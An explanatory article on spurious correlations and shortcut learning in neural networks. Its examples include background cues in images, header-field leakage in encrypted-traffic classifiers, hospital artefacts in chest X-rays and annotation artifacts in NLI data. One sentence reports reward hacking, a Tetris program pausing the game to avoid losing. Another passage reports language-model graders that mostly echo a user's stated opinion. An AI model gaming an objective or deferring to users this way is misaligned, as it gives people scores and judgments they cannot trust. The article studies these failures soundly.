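# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in neural networks

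## What a spurious correlation is and why a test set can hide it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where the model is meant to be used. A model that relies on such a link has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that scores well on ordinary tests but fails when the link no longer holds. For example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can do well at recognising cows by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that seemed to classify cows well but failed when the cow was on a beach.

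### Training and testing

Supervised learning begins with examples. Each one pairs an input, say a photograph or a chest X-ray, with a label, the answer a model ought to give for it. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights; it takes the input and returns a score for each possible label. A loss function condenses the gap between those scores and the correct label into one number, which is small when the right answer gets a high score. Gradient descent works out which way to nudge each weight so that the loss falls, nudges all of them slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, a network f and a loss ℓ, training pushes down the quantity

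(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which is the average loss over the training examples. This ordinary way of training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Nothing in the formula concerns the reason why a feature goes with a label. The shape of the animal is a core feature, one that determines the label in all the conditions of interest, and grass is not, but both lower the loss on a typical photograph of a cow.

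To find out whether the network has learned anything beyond its training examples, engineers shuffle the data, train on perhaps 80% of it and measure accuracy on the other 20%, the test set. This reliably catches a network that has merely memorised its training photographs, because it will do badly on the test set. But shuffling also makes the two parts alike. Statisticians call such samples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A random split therefore contains no distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later.

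### A cue that is right 95% of the time

A hypothetical dataset contains 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 9,500 of them, the majority group, the background matches the animal, with grass behind the cows and sand behind the camels. The other 500, the minority group, show cows on sand and camels on grass. The shortcut of labeling by background gives the right label for every photograph in the majority group and the wrong label for every one in the minority group. If an engineer randomly sets aside 2,000 photographs for testing, about 1,900 will come from the majority group and 100 from the minority group.

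Suppose the trained model classifies photographs by background alone. It gets the 1,900 right and the 100 wrong, so the engineer records 95% accuracy on photographs that weren't in the training set. Its accuracy on the minority group is zero. If the engineer then deploys the model where the correlation is reversed, with 95% of cows on sand, its accuracy is 5%. The accuracy of such a model is the share of cases in which the cue agrees with the label. The table compares it with a second model, which uses only the animal's shape and is right 93% of the time whatever the background.

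| Test photographs | Cue agrees with label | Model that reads only the cue | Model that reads only the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| Correlation reversed | 5% | 5% | 93% |
| Minority group only | 0% | 0% | 93% |

The random split cannot expose the shortcut, because the test photographs come from the same collection and contain the same correlation. A larger test set does not help. Increasing it from 2,000 photographs to 200,000 reduces the sampling error on the 95% from about half a percentage point to about a twentieth of a point, but the estimate still applies only to photographs collected in this way. Anyone who chooses between the two models by test accuracy will wrongly choose the one that ignores the animal.

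A breakdown by group would have helped. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a group as a pair of label and spurious attribute, which gives four groups for the cows and camels. It contrasts the average loss, which ERM minimises, with the loss on the worst group. The corresponding accuracy measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero for the model that classifies by the background. But this can be measured only if someone has thought of the background and recorded it.

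One might hope that a network able to read both features would at least prefer the animal. On this data it has no reason to. A shape reading that is right 93% of the time gives odds of about 13 to 1 for the label it favours, while the background gives odds of 19 to 1. When they disagree, the better bet is the background, so the most accurate rule available on the training distribution is to follow the background every time. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive the general form. They assume that the cue and the relevant content are independent once the label is fixed, and that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. Its log-odds for label 1 are then the log-odds from the content alone plus a term that depends only on the cue's value s:

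λ(s) = log [ P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0) ].

For the 95% cue this term is log 19, or about 2.9, in one direction or the other. Content has to favour a label by more than 19 to 1 before it can overturn the cue. So a perfect optimiser would take this shortcut too. (With a shape reading that was right 99% of the time the better bet would be the animal, though a network may still settle on the background because it is the simpler pattern, a tendency known as simplicity bias.)

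Matton and colleagues also ran essentially the cow experiment on six open-weight language models, which had to grade solutions to maths problems as correct or incorrect. After each solution they added a sentence giving the user's opinion of it, and they arranged the training data so that the opinion "incorrect" followed 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. They then tested the models on one fixed set of solutions with the opinions attached in different ways. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

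When the user's opinions followed the training pattern, models trained only on the answer averaged 0.964. They averaged 0.583 when the opinions were unrelated to correctness and 0.077 when the pattern was reversed. Their accuracy on the reversed test was 6.4%, close to the 5% calculated for a model that uses only the cue. When the same models were trained on data in which the opinion carried no information, they stayed near 0.79 on all three tests. On the test that matched the training pattern, the models that mostly repeated the user's opinion therefore scored higher (0.96) than the models that could grade mathematics (0.79).

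The models do not always rely on the cue so completely. In a second task, they had to tell attorneys from paralegals by short biographies, with gender as the 95% cue, and their accuracy on the reversed test was 38.6%. It is presumably easier to identify an occupation from a biography than an error in a page of algebra, so the content outweighs the cue more often.

### Test sets that hide the shortcut in other ways

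A test set can hide a shortcut even if it doesn't contain the training correlation. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect drusen, a kind of deposit, in scans of the retina. They added a faint artificial filter to some scans so that its presence matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The dataset's own test images had no filter, and on those the ordinary ERM model reached an AUROC of 99 (100 is perfect). When half the test images had the filter, regardless of diagnosis, the AUROC was 92. When the correlation was reversed, it was 74 and varied a good deal between training runs.

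In their chest X-ray dataset, the label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the cue was the patient's sex. The ERM model scored 79 on both the dataset's own test and a balanced one, so it seemed stable. On the reversed test it scored 46, slightly worse than guessing. A balanced test mixes cases where the cue helps with cases where it hurts, so its average score can look merely mediocre. The 79 was a poor result, but that is clear only from comparison with a second model, trained on rebalanced data, which scored 88 on the same images.

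Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular fake-news corpus, an extreme case in which all the genuine articles come from one newswire and the fake ones come from other outlets. A classifier given only each article's subject label got a perfect F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) because the two classes share no subject labels. DistilBERT, a small language model that Verma trained on the text without those labels, scored 0.9995 on held-out articles about familiar topics. On unfamiliar topics it scored 0.689, even after Verma corrected for the changed share of fake articles. Random splits can also put related examples in both the training and test sets. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) notes that splitting encrypted network traffic by packet can put packets from one connection in both sets, and some packet fields identify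 the connection.

### Rules that fit, rules that pass and rules that transfer

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared in the early 1900s to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see and what the questioner knew. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Changing the questioner had not exposed this cue, because anyone who knew the answer gave it. Pfungst had to break the link between the cue and the right answer to detect the problem, which machine-learning researchers still call the Clever Hans effect.

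Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules into nested sets. The largest contains every possible rule, most of them useless. Some of these rules fit the training set, and some of those also pass an i.i.d. test. The smallest set contains the rules that also work on data from a different distribution, including the intended solution. Shortcuts pass the i.i.d. test but fail on such data.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve the task by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules pass an i.i.d. test, so the test result doesn't show which one the network uses. A simple three-layer network used position, and its accuracy dropped to chance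 when the shapes were moved. Randomising the size of the shapes would have exposed a network that counted pixels. The choice of network also matters, because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and so could not have taken the position shortcut.

This is a form of underspecification, which means that the training data do not single out one solution. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that, as a result, two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new data. They conclude that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed general systems. That seems right for tests that resemble the training data. A test that deliberately breaks a correlation does distinguish networks that rely on it from networks that don't, but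 someone has to suspect the correlation first.

Two other failures are easy to confuse with shortcut learning. A model that overfits to noise has learned accidents of its particular training examples, and an ordinary i.i.d. test exposes this. Reward hacking means scoring well on a badly specified objective, as when a Tetris-playing program learned to pause the game to avoid losing. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as shortcut learning in another setting, but the distinction is useful because a shortcut can arise even when every label is correct.

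### Spurious for what use?

Statisticians use the word differently, calling a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, whether it arose by chance or through a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight, which both depend on the phase of the moon. The link between them is spurious in this sense, but a model that predicted the tide from the brightness of the night might do fairly well and would continue to do so.

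Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common objection, in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation fails to generalise to new data. Others objected that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it caused social or ethical harm (28%), or that a human would not use it (18%). Many papers raised more than one of these objections, all of which depend on what somebody wants the model to do.

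The same feature can therefore be legitimate in one deployment and a shortcut in another. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and that used each hospital's rate of pneumonia in its predictions. That rate is useful for deciding which scans from those same hospitals a radiologist should open first, but the token provides no such information at a new hospital. Using context is not wrong in itself, either. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, notes that people use it too, and counts a background feature as harmful only when it is enough to trigger a label with the object absent.

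A developer has to specify the conditions of interest before calling a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang observe that every correlation fails in some possible distribution, so requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make all of them spurious. In their reading, papers rarely specify these conditions.

A stable correlation can also cause harm. Online abuse disproportionately targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups predict toxic comments in the training data and will probably keep predicting them in use. A filter that relies on this link will flag harmless comments in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. Its average accuracy may be excellent even though its errors fall on the people who wrote those comments.

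## How packet headers reveal the label in network traffic classification

The cues that match the label in recordings of internet traffic are harder to notice than grass behind a cow, because they are numbers in technical fields that most people never look at. In 2022 a research group reported a neural network that identified the website behind a single encrypted packet 97% of the time, and other groups soon published similar scores. Much of that accuracy depended on fields that showed which connection the packet came from.

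### Packets, headers and flows

A computer that sends data over the internet cuts it into packets, most of them no longer than about 1,500 bytes. Each packet consists of a payload, which is a piece of the data, and several headers in front of it with the information needed for delivery. The IP header holds the addresses of the sending and receiving machines. The next header is usually that of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). It holds a port number for each end, which keeps the connections of different programs apart, and counters that let the receiver put the packets in order and notice if one is missing. All the packets of one network connection make up a flow. Software sorts packets into flows by five values: the two addresses, the two ports and the protocol.

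Encryption hides the payload but leaves these headers readable because routers need them. Under TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures most web pages, an observer can learn nothing from the encrypted data except its length. At the start of a connection, however, the browser usually sends the site's name in plain text, in a field called the server name indication (SNI), though a newer extension encrypts this field too.

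Network operators want to identify the application or website behind each flow so that they can, for example, prioritise video calls or detect malware. They used to rely on port numbers or search the payload for keywords. But many applications no longer use fixed ports, and keyword searches don't work on encrypted payloads, so researchers turned to machine learning. A classifier can work on a whole flow, where packet sizes and timing depend partly on the page's content, or on one packet at a time, where it has only the packet's length, direction and headers.

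In *ET-BERT*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2022) adapted a language model to this second, harder task. They pre-trained it on about 30 gigabytes of unlabelled traffic to fill in hidden bytes and judge whether two pieces of traffic belonged together. They then fine-tuned it on labelled packets, including a new dataset of 120 websites recorded on a Chinese research network between March and July 2021 and labelled by SNI. They deleted the IP header and the ports because addresses and ports could reveal the site, but they kept the rest of the TCP header. ET-BERT reached a macro F1 (the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores) of 97.4% on the 120 websites.

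Lin and colleagues attributed this result to patterns in the encrypted data, which they thought existed because real ciphers are not perfectly random. To support this, they ran 15 statistical tests on each of five ciphers and took any p-value below 1 as a sign of imperfect randomness. But perfectly random data would produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four of their 75 values are below 0.05, which is about what chance would give.

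A direct test also found no such patterns. In *SoK*, a review of encrypted traffic classifiers, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained ET-BERT to sort traffic into ten classes from encrypted payloads alone. It averaged 12% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, and still averaged 12% after they overwrote every encrypted byte with the same value. YaTC, another model, which keeps track of where each packet ends, averaged 30% on the real payloads and 39% on the overwritten ones. It was apparently using payload length, and the encrypted content only made it less accurate. Garcia, Bartlett and colleagues had found an earlier hint of this in 2022. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Per-packet Encrypted Network Traffic Classification*, they cut each packet down to its first 60 bytes, roughly the headers, and retrained a classifier, whose average F1 rose slightly.

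### From a sequence number to a website

If the payload doesn't help predict the label, the model must be relying on the headers. The most revealing header fields that ET-BERT kept are probably the sequence and acknowledgment numbers, the two counters TCP uses to keep data in order.

When two computers open a TCP connection, each picks a random starting number from about 4.3 billion possibilities and numbers every byte it sends by counting up from there. A packet's sequence number is the number of its first byte, and its acknowledgement number is the number of the next byte the sender expects from the other side. Suppose a server starts at 2,841,306,112 and sends 40,000 bytes of a web page. All its packets in that connection will have sequence numbers within 40,000 of the start, a band that covers about a hundred-thousandth of the possible range. Their acknowledgement numbers will stay in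 another narrow band, just above the browser's starting number.

Unrelated flows rarely have similar sequence and acknowledgement numbers. In the 120-website dataset, which contains 46,372 flows, a packet's sequence number will by chance be within 100,000 of those of about two other flows. Both numbers should be that close to another flow's for only about one packet in 10,000. The two counters therefore act as an implicit flow identifier, a field or set of fields that reveals which flow a packet belongs to without being meant to. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, liken the pair to a random identifier of about 64 bits.

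This would do no harm if the test packets came from new connections, but studies that classify single packets have usually used a per-packet split, which shuffles the packets individually. ET-BERT's split put 80% of the data in the training set, 10% in a validation set and 10% in the test set. For a test packet from a flow of five packets, the chance that none of the other four is in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So for nearly every test packet from a flow of five or more, the training set will contain another packet from the same flow, with the same label and almost the same numbers.

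The model only has to learn that a certain range of sequence numbers goes with a certain website. It doesn't have to represent the flow itself. ET-BERT reads bytes in pairs, so the first half of a sequence number can reach it as one token, the equivalent of a word. That token changes at most once while the sender transmits fewer than 65,536 bytes, so the model can associate it with the label in training and apply the association to a test packet from the same flow. The next time somebody visits the website, the two computers will pick new starting numbers and the association will be useless.

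Wickramasinghe and colleagues list several other fields that can mark a session or the time of its recording:

| Header field | What it is for | Why packets of one flow resemble each other |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence and acknowledgement numbers | Ordering bytes and confirming receipt | Random start, then small steps |
| TCP timestamps | Measuring the round-trip time | Clock readings taken moments apart |
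| IP identification | Reassembling split packets | Random start, then counts up |
| IP header checksum | Detecting errors | Computed from header fields that barely change |
| TCP window size | Limiting how much the other side sends | Depends on buffers and congestion at the time |

Many of the 27 studies in their review had taken care to hide addresses and ports. None had hidden the fields in the table. (A tool called BiasSeeker, which *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) introduces, searches for fields like these automatically.)

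### What happens when the leak is closed

The obvious remedy is a per-flow split, which puts all the packets of a flow in either the training set or the test set. Zhao and colleagues tried this on ET-BERT and four other published models. They also changed the data and the model one step at a time to find out where ET-BERT's score came from. If the 120 websites were equally common, guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The results for these websites were as follows.

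| Version of the experiment | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-packet split, data unchanged | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps randomised in the test set only | 19.5% | 15.4% |
| The same fields randomised in both training and test sets | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Data unchanged, no pre-training | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| Per-flow split | 28.0% | 21.5% |

The fall to 19.5% leaves little doubt that the trained model depended on the three fields. Losing the information in them may not explain the whole 78-point drop, however, because the test packets had also become unlike anything in the training set. A random sequence number may even fall in the range of another website's flow and mislead the model, whereas a blank would only remove information. *Shortcut in Generalization* reports that zeroing the IP addresses only in the test set lowered the macro F1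 of YaTC and another model, NetMamba, by 11 to 13 points on a malware dataset. When the addresses were zeroed in the training data too, both models scored as well as they had with the original addresses. Neither model needed the addresses to reach its usual score, so the loss had come from the unfamiliar input.

Randomising the fields in the training data as well removes that problem, because the model learns from the start not to rely on them. ET-BERT then scored 52.2%, so 45 points of its accuracy depended on information it could not replace. That probably understates how much the original model used the three fields, since a retrained model can learn to use other fields that the original neglected. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found this kind of substitution when they retrained ET-BERT to classify single packets from ten of the 120 websites. With addresses and ports already randomised,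 it scored 97%. Its accuracy fell to 96% when they also randomised the counters and checksums, and to 94% when they randomised the timestamps and window sizes instead. Randomising both groups together reduced it to 83%, so testing each group separately would have made all these fields seem unimportant.

A per-flow split doesn't require anyone to list the identifying fields in advance, because whatever identifies a flow is of little use if none of that flow's packets are in the training set. The fall from 97.4% to 28.0% is an imprecise measure of the leak, however, because the two training sets also differ in size and balance. For the per-flow version, Zhao and colleagues reduced every website's data to the size of the smallest, which left 822 training packets for each. For the per-packet version, they took 80% of the data. They report that ET-BERT classified whole flows better with the original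 proportions, so some of the 69-point fall must reflect the smaller training set.

*Shortcut in Generalization* provides better evidence that shared flows are the cause. It varied the number of packets kept from each flow. With one packet per flow, no flow can be on both sides of a per-packet split, and the two kinds of split gave nearly the same score. The gap between their scores widened as more packets were kept, reaching 17.8 points on a dataset of VPN and ordinary traffic and 4.3 points on the malware dataset.

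Removing the pre-training lowered ET-BERT's score by only 0.3 points, which Zhao and colleagues take as a strong sign that the pre-training is mostly useless. It evidently was on this test, but the leak takes the score to 97%, so pre-training could add very little. In Lin and colleagues' own experiment, with no more than 100 training packets for each of 17 applications, removing the pre-training lowered the macro F1 from 94.0% to 56.4%. Pre-training clearly helped there, though it may only have helped the model learn to use the leak from fewer examples.

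When Zhao and colleagues froze the pre-trained part of ET-BERT and trained only a small classifier on its output, accuracy was 17.5%, even with the per-packet split. Before fine-tuning, 71% of packets had no packet from the same website among their five nearest neighbours in the model's representation. After fine-tuning, all five neighbours came from the same website for 97% of packets. The model had learned nearly everything it used to tell the sites apart during fine-tuning.

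Like ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba did much worse with a per-flow split. YaTC fell from 98.2% to 36.6% and NetMamba from 97.4% to 40.7%. Simpler models can exploit the leak too. Zhao and colleagues used a per-packet split to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the header fields. It scored 98.9% with IP addresses and 92.6% without them. In their chart of the features that mattered most without IP addresses, the top two are the window size and the time-to-live, which falls by one at each router and so hints at how far away the server is. The acknowledgement number is third and the sequence number fifth, although the paper's text describes these two as the most important. Such rankings are a rough guide when several fields carry the same information, because the trees may use any of them.

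Models can still recognise a website from encrypted traffic. When Zhao and colleagues gave them whole flows of at least five packets, still with a per-flow split, the best model, netFound, identified the website 90.8% of the time. It was given packet sizes and the intervals between packets, but no addresses or ports. Identifying the website from a single packet turned out to be much harder than the published scores implied. Some later work has adopted the stricter test, including *NetCoFi* (2026), which uses per-flow splits for both single packets and whole flows on the same 120 websites.

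### When an IP address is a fair signal

A per-flow split stops a model from exploiting identifiers that change with every connection, but not those that stay the same, most obviously the server's IP address. If a site's flows all go to one server, a model can memorise the address from the training flows and recognise it in the test flows.

Zhao and colleagues' own model, Pcap-Encoder, benefits a good deal from IP addresses. They built it on the language model T5, which they trained to reconstruct packets and answer questions about header fields, such as a packet's destination address. With its pre-trained part frozen and a per-flow split, it reached a macro F1 of 63.7% on the 120 websites, far ahead of the other models. Without IP addresses, it scored 13.0%.

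The other models never had the addresses, because their designers had deleted or scrambled them. Under the same conditions, ET-BERT scored 6.7% and TrafficFormer, a later model of the same type, scored 24.0%, so Pcap-Encoder does worse than TrafficFormer without the address. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Pcap-Encoder is the only model with a useful representation of traffic, but its lead on this task seems to come almost entirely from the address. Its score of 13.0% without addresses may be too low, though, because a frozen model cannot adjust to their absence. The random forest, which the researchers retrained from scratch, fell from 78.0% to 39.4%, and two other tree-based methods also lost about half their score.

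Whether relying on the server address is a shortcut depends on where the model will be used. If an operator wants to measure how much traffic goes to a known list of sites, the address is a good signal, because tomorrow's flows will mostly go to the same servers as today's. A lookup table might even do the job without machine learning. The address becomes a shortcut if the model is supposed to recognise a site after it has moved to another server, or on a network where the same name leads to a different machine. *FlowCLIP* (2026) notes that address-based classifiers can fail when services change their addresses, as some services on content delivery networks do. These networks are shared fleets of servers that store copies of many companies' pages.

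The address of the client, the machine that opened the connection, is much harder to justify as a feature. It correlates with the label only because of who happened to use which application during the recording. *Shortcut in Generalization* tested YaTC on the dataset of VPN and ordinary traffic, with each client's traffic placed entirely in either the training set or the test set. YaTC's macro F1 was 23.2%, compared with 78.3% when the split only kept individual flows from appearing in both sets.

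Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, propose a check that takes seconds. Before training the real model, they fit a small decision tree to a single identifier, such as the server address, and see how well it predicts the label under each way of splitting the data. On a month of traffic from a national research network, the server address alone gave a macro F1 of 0.772. The score fell to 0.026 when the test set contained only servers not seen in training.

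They also trained a neural network on the same traffic, using only packet sizes, directions and timing, and summary statistics of each flow. It scored 0.78 whether they split the flows at random, by day, by date or by client, but 0.59 when the test servers were absent from the training data. The network never received any addresses, so it must have learned how particular servers behave, which means that deleting addresses from the input doesn't stop a model from depending on the server's identity.

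The second dataset, which consists of 75 recordings of a single application each, gave a similar result. Again without any identifiers in its input, the network scored 0.992 with a random split and 0.567 when each recording was kept entirely in either the training set or the test set. The second score is lower than it should be because some applications have only one or two recordings. In one of the splits, for example, all the traffic from the game Roblox was in the test set.

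Sharma and colleagues recommend adopting whichever split makes every decision tree trained on a single identifier fail. This seems very useful as a warning, but it is too strict a rule for the operator with the known list of sites, because on the research network it would require testing only on unfamiliar servers. Training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic would be closer to that operator's situation. When Sharma and colleagues did this, the neural network's performance did not drop, which suggests that what it had learned about individual servers remained valid for at least a few days. Their dataset covers four weeks, which is too short to show what happens when services move.

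### Port numbers in the ISCX dataset

The server's port can be genuine evidence of the application, since many services still listen on a standard port. The client's port is usually a temporary number that the operating system picks for each new connection, so it identifies the flow and little else.

In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) examined the ports in ISCX VPN-nonVPN, the dataset of VPN and ordinary traffic that many of these studies use. They described each flow by its source port, destination port and protocol, leaving out addresses and sequence numbers. On average across 15 applications, 87% of an application's combinations occurred in no other application, and these carried 78% of its packets. For Netflix, 88% of the combinations were unique but carried only 23% of the packets, because most of its data travelled over a few combinations that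 other applications also used.

Much of this uniqueness probably comes from the temporary ports. SCP and SFTP, two ways of copying files, normally use the same server port, 22. Yet 99% of the packets of each had a combination of ports that no other application shared. A model that has learned those combinations knows which connections the researchers recorded and has learned very little about file transfer. *Shortcut in Generalization* supports this reading. On the same dataset, a classifier that used only the destination port lost 48 points of macro F1 when a per-flow split replaced the per-packet one. (In packets that a server sends back, the destination port is the client's temporary one.)

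Cherepanov and colleagues then trained a tree-based classifier on only the two ports and the TCP sequence number of each packet, and it reached 93.3% accuracy. A convolutional network that used the first 600 bytes of each packet, with the addresses masked, reached 93.6%, so the hundreds of extra bytes barely improved accuracy. The network's accuracy fell to 50.2% when they masked the ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers at test time, but recovered to 91.1% when they retrained it with those fields masked.

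As with ET-BERT, the drop at test time reflects both lost information and unfamiliar input. The recovery shows that the network could classify traffic without the masked fields, but it may have replaced them with other shortcuts, such as the TCP timestamps, which Cherepanov and colleagues did not mask. The network may also have used unencrypted content. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9% of the sessions in this dataset, a standard benchmark for classifying encrypted traffic, are not encrypted.

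## How shortcuts get into images, medical scans and text

People introduce most of the misleading cues in photographs, medical scans and text when they take the pictures, pool the records or write the sentences, usually without noticing. A TCP sequence number, by contrast, is in a packet because the protocol requires it.

### What people photograph

The link between cows and grass exists before anyone collects a dataset, because cows graze. Such a link can also make a network report an animal that isn't there. Geirhos and colleagues mention green, hilly landscapes without any animals that a network may label as a herd of grazing sheep. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they cope much better when the surroundings are missing. (Waterbirds, a widely used test dataset, recreates the problem by pasting birds onto land or water.)

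Texture is a less obvious case, because an elephant's skin is part of what an elephant looks like. In ordinary photographs, texture is often enough to identify the animal, so a network can learn to classify it without also using its shape. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Texture becomes a shortcut when the model has to recognise drawings or toys. One remedy is to train on stylised images, where the texture no longer matches the object.

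Tests for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, contain similar regularities. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that in CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is nearer, books are the right answer 60 of the 64 times they are an option, and a bookcase is never right in 42 questions. A model can therefore almost always choose books and rule out a bookcase. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test, because training data from the same question generator contains them too.

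### Which hospital a scan came from

Researchers who need many medical scans often combine collections from several hospitals, which differ in equipment and in how ill their patients are. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the Mount Sinai scans, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans. Many Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to leave the ward for an X-ray, and the hospital's pneumonia label also included scans where the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

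On new scans from both hospitals combined, the network scored an AUROC of 0.931. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score is higher because, in about 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares, the scan with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A model that ranked the combined scans only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

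At a third site, Indiana University's hospital network, the score was 0.815, so the 0.931 overstated how well the model would do at a new site. Pooling the data may still have helped, since models trained on only one of the two hospitals scored 0.725 and 0.756 at Indiana.

Zech and colleagues then tested the mechanism directly by drawing five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia but differed in how many of the cases came from each hospital.

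| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on scans from hospitals it had trained on and the worse it did on scans from Indiana. The improvement is well established, but the decline is less certain because Indiana's data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals in the last column overlap.

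Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a scan came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Removing the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Using data from one hospital isn't a complete solution either. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans without an error in 6,254 images. The two departments had different rates of pneumonia and used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

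### COVID-19 scans from separate collections

In early 2020 there were few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so developers took positive cases from one source and negative cases from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this design with 408 positive images, mostly cut from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 scans from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from Spain.

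DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out what the networks were using. X-rays carry a small marker showing left or right, and its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative scan raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold for the negative scan and reduced them to less than 1/250 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative scan to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive scans, also raised the odds. These are single examples, chosen because other methods had already highlighted the features, so they show that a marker can affect a prediction but not how often it determines one.

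DeGrave and colleagues expected better results from a second dataset, in which the positive and negative scans both came from the Valencia region of Spain, but networks trained on it also failed on the other dataset. The positive scans came from several hospitals and the negative ones from an earlier collection at a single hospital, and this difference was apparently enough to create a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this explanation. It tested COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast that could give away the label, and found them in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positive scans. The test covered only sharpness and contrast, so those three datasets may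 contain other shortcuts.

Testing a network at a new hospital can fail to expose a shortcut. A network can detect a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, in images from hospitals it wasn't trained on. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new one, a network that relies on it will pass the test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

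### What annotators write

In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, though the task should be close to impossible without the premise. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35%.

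The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses had found quick ways to produce them. For a contradiction, they often added "not" or "nobody", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which conflicts with nearly any activity. For a true statement, they replaced "dog" with "animal". For a statement that might be true, they invented a purpose, which made the hypothesis longer. SNLI's instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their example, based on two dogs running through a field, used "animals outdoors" in the true statement and puppies running "to catch a stick" in the one that might be true.

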